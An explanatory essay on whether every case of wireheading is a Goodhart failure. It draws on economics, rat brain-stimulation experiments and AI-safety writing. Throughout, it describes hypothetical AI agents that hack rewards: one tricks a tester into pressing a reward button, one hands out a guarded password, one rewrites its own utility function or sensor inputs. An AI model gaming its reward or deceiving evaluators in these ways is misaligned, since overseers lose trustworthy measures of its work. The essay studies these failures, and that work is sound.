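# Wireheading and Goodhart's Law: Is Every Case of Wireheading a Goodhart Failure?

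## What are Goodhart's law, Goodhart's curse and wireheading?

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimises it. The law comes from monetary economics, and social scientists and AI researchers have since applied it more widely. An agent is wireheading when it gets a high reward or score by acting on whatever produces the score, instead of achieving what the score stands for. The word comes from science fiction, which took the idea from experiments on rats. Both terms now appear in discussions of AI systems that score well but do badly at what the score stands for, and they are easy to confuse.

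Suppose an employer wants healthier staff and pays a bonus for every thousand steps an employee's pedometer counts. The employee is the *agent*, the person or system that chooses the actions. The bonus is the *reward*, which the agent gets through its choices and which shapes what it does next. Health is the *intended goal*, what the employer wants, usually written V. The step count is a *proxy* for health, a measurable stand-in that the agent optimises instead, written U. The pedometer is part of the *measurement channel*, the part of the world whose output the employer relies on for information about V.

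For a few weeks the scheme may well work. People take the stairs, and U and V go up together. Then one employee walks on a bad knee until it needs surgery, and another clips the pedometer to a dog. Both have excellent step counts and neither is getting healthier. The two failures differ, because only the first employee took the steps that the pedometer counted.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the quantity of money to try to control inflation. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, describes what happened in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country chose the monetary aggregate (a way of measuring the money in the economy) that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust made some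 of this unsurprising, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart turned this into a law. Any observed statistical regularity, he said, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it more or less as a joke, and based it on a limited set of observations without deeper analysis. The best-known version is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier, but it is also a stronger claim because it drops Goodhart's "tend to".

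Goodhart argues that the regularity collapses mainly because people adjust. A new target gives the people under it an incentive to meet it, and the old relationship held only while they had no such incentive. (Economists know this point as the Lucas critique.) He also makes a point that gets less attention. The authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. For example, an employer who has boasted about the step scheme may overlook the trick with the dog.

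The American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the same problem in education. He wrote in 1976 that achievement tests are a fair measure of schooling until the scores become the goal of the teaching. He said that the scores then lose their value as a measure and also distort the teaching.

A *Goodhart failure* is any case in which optimising a proxy breaks its link to the intended goal, so that the agent serves the goal worse than the proxy indicates. The definition covers any cause, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

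### The optimizer's curse

In Goodhart's account, people respond to the target. A score can also mislead without any such response, just because someone picked the option with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a person who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect its actual value to be lower than the estimate. This holds even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

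The reason is that an option can rank highest by being good or by being overestimated, and picking the highest-ranked option selects for both. In the article's simplest case, three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse. Even if every bidder's guess at an item's worth is right on average, the winner probably guessed too high.

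That example is mild, because all the options are equally good and the chooser loses nothing except an illusion. It gets much worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose an agent has ten options:

- five are truly worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2;
- five are truly worth −20 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 100.

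All the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero. The agent takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest.

The highest of five independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The highest estimate among the good options therefore averages 10 + 1.163 × 2, or about 12.3, and the highest among the bad options averages −20 + 1.163 × 100, or about 96.3.

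To beat 12.3, a bad option needs an upward error of more than 32.3. That is only about a third of the error's standard deviation, so each bad option has roughly a 37% chance of winning this way. The chance that all five fall short is about 0.63⁵, or just under 0.1, so the agent picks a bad option about nine times in ten. Averaged over all cases, including those where no bad option wins, the agent expects a value of about 99 and gets about −17.

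The agent picks the bad options because it knows least about them, not because anyone rigged the estimates. Looking at more options makes the problem worse. With twenty bad options instead of five, the best-looking one has an expected estimate of about 167, and the agent avoids the bad ones only about once in ten thousand tries.

Smith and Winkler also describe a standard correction. The agent starts with a prior expectation of what options like these are worth and moves each estimate towards it, adjusting the noisier estimates more. This works if the agent knows how noisy its estimates are. If it badly misjudges the noise in its estimates for some options, a wide enough search will tend to find those options.

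### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result *Goodhart's curse*. If designers give a powerful agent a proxy U that they hope matches their real values V, and the agent neutrally optimises U, it will in effect seek out cases where U is higher than V.

"Neutrally" means that the agent need not want to cheat anyone, or even know that V exists. It looks for high values of U, and it is unusually likely to find them where the designers' errors make U too high. In the example above, 96.3 is the value of U for the best-looking bad option, and −20 is the value of V. Here, though, the error can be in the definition of the goal as well as in the agent's estimates, so an agent with perfect information about the world could still run into it. A more capable agent also searches more possibilities, so it finds flaws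 that a weaker one would miss.

The standard example is a machine that maximises smiles, which its builders chose as a proxy for happiness. While the machine is weak, the easiest smiles to get may well come from happy people. A vastly more powerful version would score higher on U by tiling the available matter with microscopic smiley faces, which leaves V at zero. Maximising smiles therefore produces no happiness, even though making people truly happy would produce more smiles than before, but only a minute fraction of the possible number.

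Optimising a proxy does not always end in disaster. Suppose the proxy U and the true goal V follow a joint bell curve, each measured in standard deviations from its own average, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The expected V of an option is then half its U, so an option 4 above average on U will be, on average, 2 above average on V. U overstates V at the chosen option, which is Goodhart's curse, but the option with the highest U still has the highest expected V. Whether optimising U leads to disaster or only to a gap between U and V depends on the shape of the error distribution.

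### Wireheading, from rats to machines

The wire in "wireheading" was originally an electrode in the brain. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was putting electrodes into the brains of rats, and one of them missed its target. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints his description of what followed. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back to that corner. Later Olds withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The current came on halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stop, and never went on to the food.

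Then the experimenters let a rat turn on the current itself by pressing a lever. It pressed about once every five seconds. When they switched the electricity off, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

The experimental record is more mixed than popular accounts usually suggest. According to AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI risk, some of the rats pressed the button until they died of hunger or thirst. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) wrote that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus went on for as long as their bodies could stand it. But the rat whose 48-hour record he plotted pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. Rats with electrodes further forward,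 including in the septal area named in the 1954 title, seemed to get enough. One of them pressed about 1,000 times when it had the lever for only an hour a day, and about the same number of times in total when it had the lever for a whole day.

Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat the lever for 20 days without a break. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, which comes to some 840,000, and it was the experimenters who stopped. (A rat cannot live that long without water, so it must have taken time off to drink.)

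The reports of deaths have some basis, though. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes studies in which rats that had to choose between stimulation and food chose stimulation even when that meant starving. The same paper claims to refute the idea that long stimulation ruins an animal's health, because its own rats received current continuously for up to six weeks and regained the weight they lost at first. But the experimenters delivered that current, so the result is evidence about how it affects a rat's body and doesn't show what a rat would give up to get it. The safest summary is that some rats, with electrodes in some places, will pass up food they need, and that the typical rat in Olds's laboratory did not keep pressing until it died.

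Larry Niven used the idea in his novella "The Organleggers", which appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging*, was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". Its detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and grinning, with an implant in his skull for sending current to the pleasure centres of his brain. In the story's world, according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), people think such addicts have only themselves to blame, since anyone who gets the implant knows what it does. The detective suspects that somebody hooked his friend up against his will. Niven's stories call a person with this habit a wirehead, and the term is still used.

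AI researchers also apply the word "wireheading" to machines. The natural candidate is a *reinforcement-learning* agent, a program that tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and learns to act in ways that increase it. An agent that could control the number directly might have no reason to do its task. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which no real computer could run, that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and favours the simpler ones.

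*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) built the possibility into a formal model. It gave each of several agents patterned on AIXI a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent acts on the world and writes a small program for the box. The box runs this program on the observation the world produces, and the agent sees only the result. The program changes nothing at the start, but the agent is free to replace it with any other.

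The reinforcement learner's reward, a number between 0 and 1, arrives as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it has to be that the box exists before it does so. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects from honest work in a world that has the box. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent will be using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns close to 1, it has to be nearly certain.

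Ring and Orseau then try three agents that have no reward signal. One pursues a goal, but it judges success by its observations, so it programs the box to show it the observations that count as success. Another wants to predict its inputs correctly, and feeds itself something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because a box that plays back the agent's own program teaches it nothing about the world outside. (They offer these results as arguments, for the most part, and not as strict theorems.)

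*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes the reinforcement learner's use of the delusion box as precisely analogous to the rat pressing its lever, because in both cases an action raises the reward directly. The other agents have no reward signal to raise, and Hibbard treats the box only as a natural way to extend the idea to them.

Ring and Orseau introduce the box with a simpler example. A designer who wants a robot to explore rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the robot learns that turning in circles earns the most reward. Like the agent with the box, it collects its reward without doing the intended task. This is a Goodhart failure, but the robot's sensors work perfectly and it leaves its inputs alone. In 2019 the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that every case of wireheading is a Goodhart failure, but that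 some Goodhart failures are not wireheading.

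## What is the argument that every case of wireheading is a Goodhart failure?

Armstrong worked towards the claim over about eighteen months, in three short posts and the comments under them. The reason he finally gave is one sentence long and isn't enough on its own, but his definition of wireheading in the same post supplies most of what's missing.

### A bot that gives away the password

In May 2018 Armstrong wrote about "rigging", his word for an agent influencing what it is supposed to be learning about. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that guards the private part of an internet forum. The bot earns reward for letting in users who are allowed to enter, and it checks whether they are allowed by asking for a password.

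Nothing goes wrong if the bot can only check passwords, or if it can also send users one fixed message asking for the password. But if it can send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and let them all in. The bot then determines whether users know the password instead of finding out whether they do.

A reader replied with a link to Goodhart's law and said that knowing the password is a very poor proxy for what the forum's owner wants, which is to admit only authorised people. Armstrong answered in one line that all forms of wireheading are variants of Goodhart's law. He gave no argument, but the example supplies most of one. If the owner gave the password only to the right people and they kept it to themselves, then knowledge of the password was an excellent proxy for being authorised, and it became a poor one when the bot started handing the password out.

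### The inspector and the button

Eight months later, Armstrong (2019) argued in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* that nobody can identify wireheading from an agent's behaviour alone. In his example, developers build an AI and invite a person to help test it. The tester is supposed to press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on the button being pressed. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

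Now suppose that the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away. The AI gets the press with the same trick, but this time it has done what the developers wanted, and Armstrong calls that efficiency. The software and the behaviour are identical in the two cases. The press is U in both, but V is good behaviour in the honest test and the press itself in the inspector's test.

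The commenter avturchin suggested a narrower definition, in which an agent wireheads when it modifies itself to get direct access to its reward function and sets the reward to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects it any more. Armstrong replied that a definition like this might make wireheading a subset of "goodharting", but only with the extra assumption, which he mentioned in passing, that a maximal reward is not what people actually want.

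Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, pointed out that whether something is a Goodhart failure also depends on whose goal it is judged against. If the press is all anyone wanted, there is no further goal for it to diverge from. His example was a heroin addict who takes the drug because he wants to feel good. The addict is getting what he wants by his own standard, but from an evolutionary perspective he is wireheading.

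That doesn't threaten Armstrong's claim, so long as whoever judges the case uses the same V for both questions. If V is feeling good, the addict is not wireheading and there is no Goodhart failure. If V is reproductive success, he is wireheading and his sense of pleasure has failed as a proxy. An apparent counterexample appears only if someone calls him a wirehead by evolution's standard and then a success by his own. (Armstrong mostly agreed with Worley, but added that addicts don't always want what they are doing. As an addict of much more minor things, such as the news, he had done things he knew he didn't want to do before, during and after doing them.)

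### The definition

In November 2019, Armstrong tried to define wireheading precisely in *Defining AI wireheading*. He started from examples, most of them about an AI that earns reward for raising air pressure and takes control of the barometers instead. He concluded that an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some implicit goal G, it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel that is intended to measure G" but that "will fail to do so after the agent's manipulation". His G is the intended goal, V.

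The goal is *implicit* because the designers need not have written it down, or even be able to. But somebody must have the goal. The inspector example shows why, since the same trick would no longer be wireheading if the developers wanted something else from the button.

The *measurement channel* can be a sensor, a wire, an internal counter or a person's stated opinion. Armstrong deliberately doesn't specify which. Other definitions, including some of his own, describe one particular situation and forbid one change to it. He thinks these are correct for the situations they describe but miss other cases. *Narrow* means that the channel is much smaller than what it measures. Armstrong needs that word to exclude other Goodhart failures, but the argument that wireheading is always a Goodhart failure doesn't depend on it.

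The agent also has to *manipulate* the channel. An agent that gets a high score because its sensor was faulty from the start hasn't wireheaded. And the channel has to *fail afterwards*. An agent that recalibrates a barometer to read more accurately has acted on the channel without wireheading.

The employee who clips the pedometer to a dog fits all of this. The pedometer is a small device meant to track the employee's health, but it now tracks the dog. The employee also has not walked, which matches the phrase "instead of moving towards G".

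Armstrong argued that "every example of wireheading is a Goodhart curse" because each one maximises a proxy and not the intended objective. The first version of the post did not include this claim. A reader then commented that wireheading is a special case of something that can happen in training, when a system learns to pursue a stand-in for the objective its trainers set. Armstrong agreed and added the line, which he thought he had already included.

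### Why maximising a proxy is not enough

Taken at face value, the reason gives this argument:

1. An agent that wireheads maximises a proxy U instead of the intended goal V.
2. Whenever an agent maximises a proxy instead of the intended goal, the result is a Goodhart failure.
3. Therefore, every case of wireheading is a Goodhart failure.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is too strong. In the earlier bell-curve example, picking the option with the highest U still gave the agent the highest expected V. When Yudkowsky named Goodhart's curse, he left open exactly when it applies, and later authors have worked out some of the conditions.

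Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the goal plus an error, U = V + X. They model optimisation as throwing away every option whose U is below some threshold m, and then raising m. Suppose that V and X follow a joint bell curve centred on zero. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c the covariance between them, which is positive if large errors tend to go with large V. For a high threshold, the expected V of the options that remain is about

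(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

Take a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0. The expected V is then about 0.8m, so a threshold of 100 on U gives an expected V of about 80. As the threshold rises, the expected V keeps growing, but the correlation between U and V among the remaining options shrinks towards zero. It is about 0.89 over all options and under 0.05 above a threshold of 100. U is then no longer useful for comparing the remaining options, which is more or less what Strathern's version of Goodhart's law predicts, but selecting on U has only increased V. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". Their result requires V to vary more than the error does (a > b), which guarantees that U and V are positively correlated to begin with.

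The effect of pushing U further depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies errors that are independent of V. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between U and V among the top options fades extremely slowly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than V's, so that huge errors are more common than huge values of V, the correlation turns negative, and pushing U further does harm.

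For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be. If the correlation between U and V is 0.9, narrowing the choice beyond the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar divide in a common way of training language models. Developers reward the model according to a learned estimate of what people prefer, and penalise it for straying too far from the model they started with. If the estimate's errors are light-tailed, meaning that large errors are rare enough, the best policies can achieve arbitrarily high V as the penalty is loosened. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward but do no better on V than the original model. When Kwa and colleagues measured actual reward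 models, the errors appeared to be light-tailed. So an agent can maximise a proxy very hard without disaster, and this may sometimes be true of the proxies developers use.

Armstrong made much the same point a month after he published the definition. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), he describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn. Either the left square or the right square gives a reward of 1 for every turn the robot spends there, and the centre square gives no reward. The robot never learns which side gives the reward, but it assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left.

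The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which earns an expected 0.501 a turn. Moving back and forth earns 0.25, because the robot spends half its time in the centre. The policy looks like a bad case of Goodhart's law, because a tiny difference in probability makes the other possibility irrelevant. But Armstrong argues that even someone who cares only about the right square would endorse the robot's rule if they had to judge it before finding out which side the robot thought more likely.

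He concludes that people fear Goodhart effects because they know things about their values that the proxy leaves out. One is that their values have diminishing returns, so a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

*All I know is Goodhart*, another of his posts, gives a more general version. If all an agent knows about the proxy's errors is that they are symmetric, so that an error of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative, the errors cancel out in expectation and the agent does best to maximise the proxy blindly. Armstrong adds that people who talk about Goodhart's law usually mean that maximising a proxy too much is bad for the true goal, not just that a proxy exists. By that standard, showing that wireheading maximises a proxy is not enough to show that it is a Goodhart failure.

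### How the definition closes the gap

The bell-curve result treats optimisation as choosing from a fixed set of options, and the relationship between U and V as already settled. An agent that wireheads changes that relationship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the relevant distinction between a correlation observed among outcomes and what will happen if an agent follows a particular policy.

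In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes an AI that earns reward from pictures of people. Every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, every other picture has the word "sad", and the reward depends on the word. The word matches the face perfectly in these pictures, so choosing for the word is the same as choosing for the smile, and there is no error to exploit. Once the AI can change the text on the pictures it produces, it produces pictures of people who aren't smiling, with "happy" written across them.

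The formula for the bell-curve case gives the same answer. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between U and V. If an agent has manipulated the channel so that its output no longer depends on V, that covariance is zero, and the expected V stays at its average however high U goes. The condition for the benign result also fails, because a + c can be zero only if the error's variance is at least as large as V's.

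This also explains why results about independent errors are a poor guide to wireheading. An agent with Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets it rewrite its own inputs, can show itself a reward of 1 whatever it does. If V is on the same scale, the error is always 1 − V, so it grows as the agent does worse, even without an unlucky draw from a heavy-tailed distribution.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example of the effect of dependence. They assume that V is never negative and that large errors are most likely when V is small. Under these assumptions, selecting for high U drives V towards zero. In one version, V averages 1 over all options but only about 0.0001 over those with U above 100.

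So the argument needs the manipulation as well as the proxy:

1. An agent that wireheads manipulates a channel meant to measure V, instead of moving towards V.
2. It does this in pursuit of a high output from the channel. That output, U, is a proxy for V.
3. After the manipulation, the channel no longer measures V.
4. By pursuing U, the agent has therefore broken the link between U and V, and its high score overstates what it has done for V.
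5. That is a Goodhart failure.

Premises 1 and 3 come from Armstrong's definition, but premise 2 does not, because his wording doesn't require the agent to want or get a high reading. A vandal who scrambles barometers for fun manipulates a measurement channel instead of changing the air pressure, and the channel then fails. Yet nobody was optimising a proxy, so it would be odd to blame Goodhart's law. Armstrong's stated reason, that wireheading maximises a proxy, excludes the vandal. The argument therefore needs both the stated reason, to show that there was optimisation, and the definition, to show that the link between proxy and target broke.

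Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes the curse as optimisation pressure making a proxy worse, "possibly" with very bad results for the true goal. By that standard, the repaired argument only has to show that the proxy gets worse, which it does. It doesn't show that V ends up lower than if the agent had never acted.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a stricter test for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward while an agent follows a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy did useful work, an agent that only wireheads earns much less true reward and counts as reward hacking. If the base policy was to sit still, the agent may earn no less, in which case it doesn't count.

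One of their test cases comes close to wireheading. A robot in a simple grid world waters tomatoes, and its true reward depends on how many plants it has watered. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Proxy and true reward are correlated under the base policy, which earns a true reward of 5.86. A robot trained on the true reward earns 8.54, but one trained on the proxy with no restraint earns 2.35, far less than the base policy.

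### Is the claim true by definition?

Armstrong's definition of wireheading makes the claim almost true by definition. He doesn't count a case as wireheading if the channel still works after the agent has acted on it, or if the agent got people what they wanted. No experiment could therefore produce a counterexample, because anyone who found a harmless case would have to classify it as something else, as Armstrong did with the trick on the inspector. His definition leaves out only one part of the argument, that the agent was seeking a high reading, and most people who use the word "wireheading" assume that already.

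The claim is still useful because it implies that people have to know what the developers want before they can call something wireheading. A program that monitors the AI's behaviour and raises an alarm whenever the AI deceives the person at the button will go off in both of Armstrong's stories. It can't distinguish them unless someone gives it information about what the developers want. Armstrong suspects that the same is true of other safety problems, such as limiting an AI's side effects or keeping it open to correction. He became convinced that solutions to these need at least a partial description of human values.

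The repaired argument also matters for testing proxies. When the trouble comes from selecting among options with random errors, a better proxy helps, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's figures show how much better it has to be. But a proxy's good record is much less reassuring when the agent can reach the channel. The captions in Armstrong's example had a perfect record until the AI could edit them. Designers who have checked that U tracks V only while the agent had no way to interfere have not tested whether it still does when the agent can.

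Armstrong's definition of wireheading includes failure, and he isn't the only one to define it that way. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes wireheading as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward "rather than" optimising what the reward is meant to encourage. But wireheading can also be defined as getting a high score by acting on whatever produces the score, regardless of the outcome. On that definition, the AI at the button is wireheading in both of Armstrong's stories, including the one in which the developers get exactly what they want.

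## Can there be wireheading without a Goodhart failure?

Wireheading can happen without a Goodhart failure if the word refers only to how an agent gets its reward. Armstrong's definition rules out harmless cases such as the trick on the inspector. But a commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the word originally referred to direct stimulation of the brain.

Some AI researchers use it in a similarly mechanical way. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short reference post, defines wireheading as an agent tampering directly with the reward signal going into its learning algorithm. Examples include an agent that sets its own reward register (the place in memory that holds the reward value) and a person who takes dopamine agonists (drugs that imitate one of the brain's signalling chemicals). This *mechanism definition* doesn't require that anyone's goal go unmet, so it leaves room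 for counterexamples to Armstrong's claim, some of them less contrived than the inspector example.

### An agent built to maximise its own register

Suppose a science museum wants an exhibit on wireheading. Its engineers write a program with a counter, let the program set the counter to any value, and make a high value the program's only goal. When a visitor presses start, the program sets the counter to its maximum. By the mechanism definition, the program has wireheaded, and the museum has what it wanted. There is no Goodhart failure, because the counter doesn't stand for anything else.

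Hardly anyone builds agents for this purpose, though. In a working system, the designers use the register to track something else, and they are worse off if the agent seizes it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. An agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its move was legal and whether somebody has just won. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its own utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, and it installs one that always returns 1.

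Whether an agent would do this depends on how it judges the future. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *hedonistic* if it scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Suppose such an agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. If honest chess scores 0.6 a step on average, the total is 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 6. If the agent installs the rule that always returns 1, the total is 10, the highest possible. A *realistic* agent scores the future with the utility function it has now, and takes into account that changing the function will change its behaviour. It leaves the function alone, because its altered self would have no reason to win at chess.

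The hedonistic agent performs perfectly under the rule it has installed. Everitt and colleagues say that its performance can be arbitrarily bad, but they measure performance by the original rule, which they assume captures what people want. Without that assumption, there would be no failure. In the museum example, the original rule already made a high counter the goal, so the program can't fall short of it.

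(Everitt and colleagues would not call the chess agent a wirehead at all. They keep the word for agents that subvert the evidence or reward coming from the environment, and treat changes to the agent itself as a separate problem. Avturchin, the commenter who proposed a narrower definition to Armstrong, wanted to use the word for almost exactly what they exclude.)

The museum's program is a sound counterexample under the mechanism definition, but it barely weakens the claim in practice, because designers can nearly always say what they wanted the number for.

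### A person who wants only pleasure

People are a harder case because nobody designed them for a purpose. According to Yudkowsky, an AI that seizes its reward is doing what it was defined to do, without internal conflict, and the result is a failure only relative to its programmers' intentions. He says human wireheads are usually divided, because they satisfy their desire for simple pleasure at the expense of their desires for things in the outside world.

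Tomasik (2014) writes a person's values as a weighted sum. A parent might give a weight of 1 to their own happiness and 0.5 to that of each of their two children. If all three have a happiness of 6, the sum is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. Suppose this parent could enter a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would make them believe that they and their family were perfectly happy. The parent's happiness would rise to 10, but the abandoned children's would fall to 1 each, so the sum would be 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11 and the parent should refuse. A parent who plugs in anyway will feel that all is well when it isn't, which is a Goodhart failure by the parent's own standard.

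If the weights on the children are set to zero, the machine offers 10 instead of 6, and no part of the person loses anything. This person is a pure hedonist, who wants pleasure for its own sake and chooses stimulation as the best way to get it.

Defenders of Armstrong's claim could answer that pleasure is still a proxy, because it evolved to steer animals towards survival and reproduction. By that standard the hedonist has failed, as Worley said of the heroin addict. But the same standard would make much of ordinary life wireheading. Tomasik reports a friend's suggestion that society as a whole is moving towards wireheading, with junk food, video games and sex with birth control. He adds that he doesn't care intrinsically about spreading his own genes. Natural selection is a process and has no goals, so if a life fails only by the standard of what selection favoured, no one's goal has gone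 unmet.

Other people do have goals, and Worley suggested that they take something like evolution's point of view when they say an addict is wasting their life. But disapproval alone doesn't make pleasure a proxy, because a stranger can dislike drugs without using the addict's pleasure to measure anything. Parents who judge how well their daughter's life is going by how happy she seems are using her happiness as a measure, and an electrode in her brain would make that measure unreliable.

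A better reply is that stimulation often fails by the hedonist's own standard too. This reply comes from an essay in favour of wireheading. *Wireheading Done Right* argues that people could in principle be happy all the time without regretting it, but accepts that the methods available when it appeared mostly don't work, because the brain counteracts them. Each dose has less effect than the one before, and when it wears off the user feels the opposite of what they wanted. Too much of a calming drug leads to a long spell of low-level anxiety, and too much of a stimulant leads to low-level depression.

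For someone who wants as much pleasure as possible over a lifetime, pleasure right now is a proxy. Suppose a dose adds 10 units of pleasure for an hour and then takes away 1 unit an hour for the next 24 hours. That hour may be the best of the week, but the user ends up 14 units worse off. This is an ordinary Goodhart failure, even if we ignore what evolution selected for and what the user's relatives want.

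Electrodes come closer to what the hedonist needs. According to *Wireheading Done Right*, electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres seems to avoid both kinds of pushback, and people who already feel good can ignore the button and do other things. The essay also lists drawbacks, including infection and the risk that some users will neglect everything else.

It also describes a subtler danger, that intense stimulation can change what a person wants. Its example is someone who can identify with their future self in 2059 and save for retirement, but who on methamphetamine identifies only with who they are for the next three to nine hours. If the drug changes a person's goals, the person who decided to take it and the person enjoying it may disagree about whether it was a success.

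The judgement a user makes before wireheading should count, because if stimulation would leave anyone satisfied, a user's satisfaction afterwards is no evidence that the choice was good. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent uses its later judgement, so it can satisfy itself by rewriting the rule it judges by. Tomasik draws the same distinction between agents that evaluate an action with the values they have before it and agents that use the values they will have afterwards.

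The remaining case is a person who wanted only pleasure before the first dose and has a method that delivers it for life. Few people are like that, and no drug in the essay's account works that well, but the case is coherent. If wireheading means raising the reward signal directly, this case is a counterexample to the claim that all wireheading is a Goodhart failure. On Armstrong's definition, the person isn't a wirehead, because nothing has replaced their original goal of pleasure.

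### Stimulation by somebody else

If the detective in Niven's story is right that somebody hooked up his friend by force, the dead man was a wirehead who never chose to be stimulated. The rats that experimenters stimulated continuously for weeks had no choice either. An agent with no say in its own stimulation isn't optimising anything, so it is hard to see how its wireheading could be a Goodhart failure.

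Whether this counts as wireheading again depends on the definition. AISafety.info describes an imaginary counter in the agent's head that tracks how satisfied the agent is. The agent is wireheaded if "something reaches inside its head" and raises the counter directly, although the agent's goals have not been achieved. That something could be another person or a short circuit.

One way to save Armstrong's claim is to distinguish being wireheaded from wireheading oneself, as a 2012 definition does. The claim is then about what agents do, not what happens to them. The definition is even stricter, because it counts an agent as wireheaded only if the agent exploits a gap between its true goal and its substitute for that goal. It counts the agent as wireheading itself only if the agent creates or looks for such a gap. A man who sits in a chair while someone else runs the current doesn't meet either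 condition, because he doesn't exploit, create or look for a gap.

Another way is to look for the optimiser outside the victim. AISafety.info also describes a powerful AI that is told to make humans happy and pumps them full of heroin. The Goodhart failure here is the AI's, since the humans have optimised nothing. The AI has pursued a feeling that its designers took as a sign of a good life, and has left out most of the rest of what makes a life good. AISafety.info notes that some pure hedonists would disagree, because they think only pleasure and pain matter.

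But this doesn't work for every case. If the friend in Niven's story was murdered by wire, the murderer wanted him dead and succeeded. The experimenters wanted to know what weeks of current would do to a rat and found out, and a short circuit has no goal. In these cases an agent has a high reward signal and unmet goals, but not because anyone optimised a proxy. They are counterexamples to the claim that every wireheaded agent is the product of a Goodhart failure, but not to the claim that every agent that *chooses* to wirehead commits one.

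### Tampering with the reward and still doing the task

An agent might tamper with its counter and then do its job anyway. Suppose the step scheme pays nothing extra for steps beyond 10,000 a day. An employee who likes walking sets the pedometer to 10,000 every morning to avoid having to think about it, and then walks 10,000 steps. The employee has tampered with the measurement channel, and the pedometer would have shown the same number if they had stayed in bed. But the number is correct, and the employer's goal is fully met.

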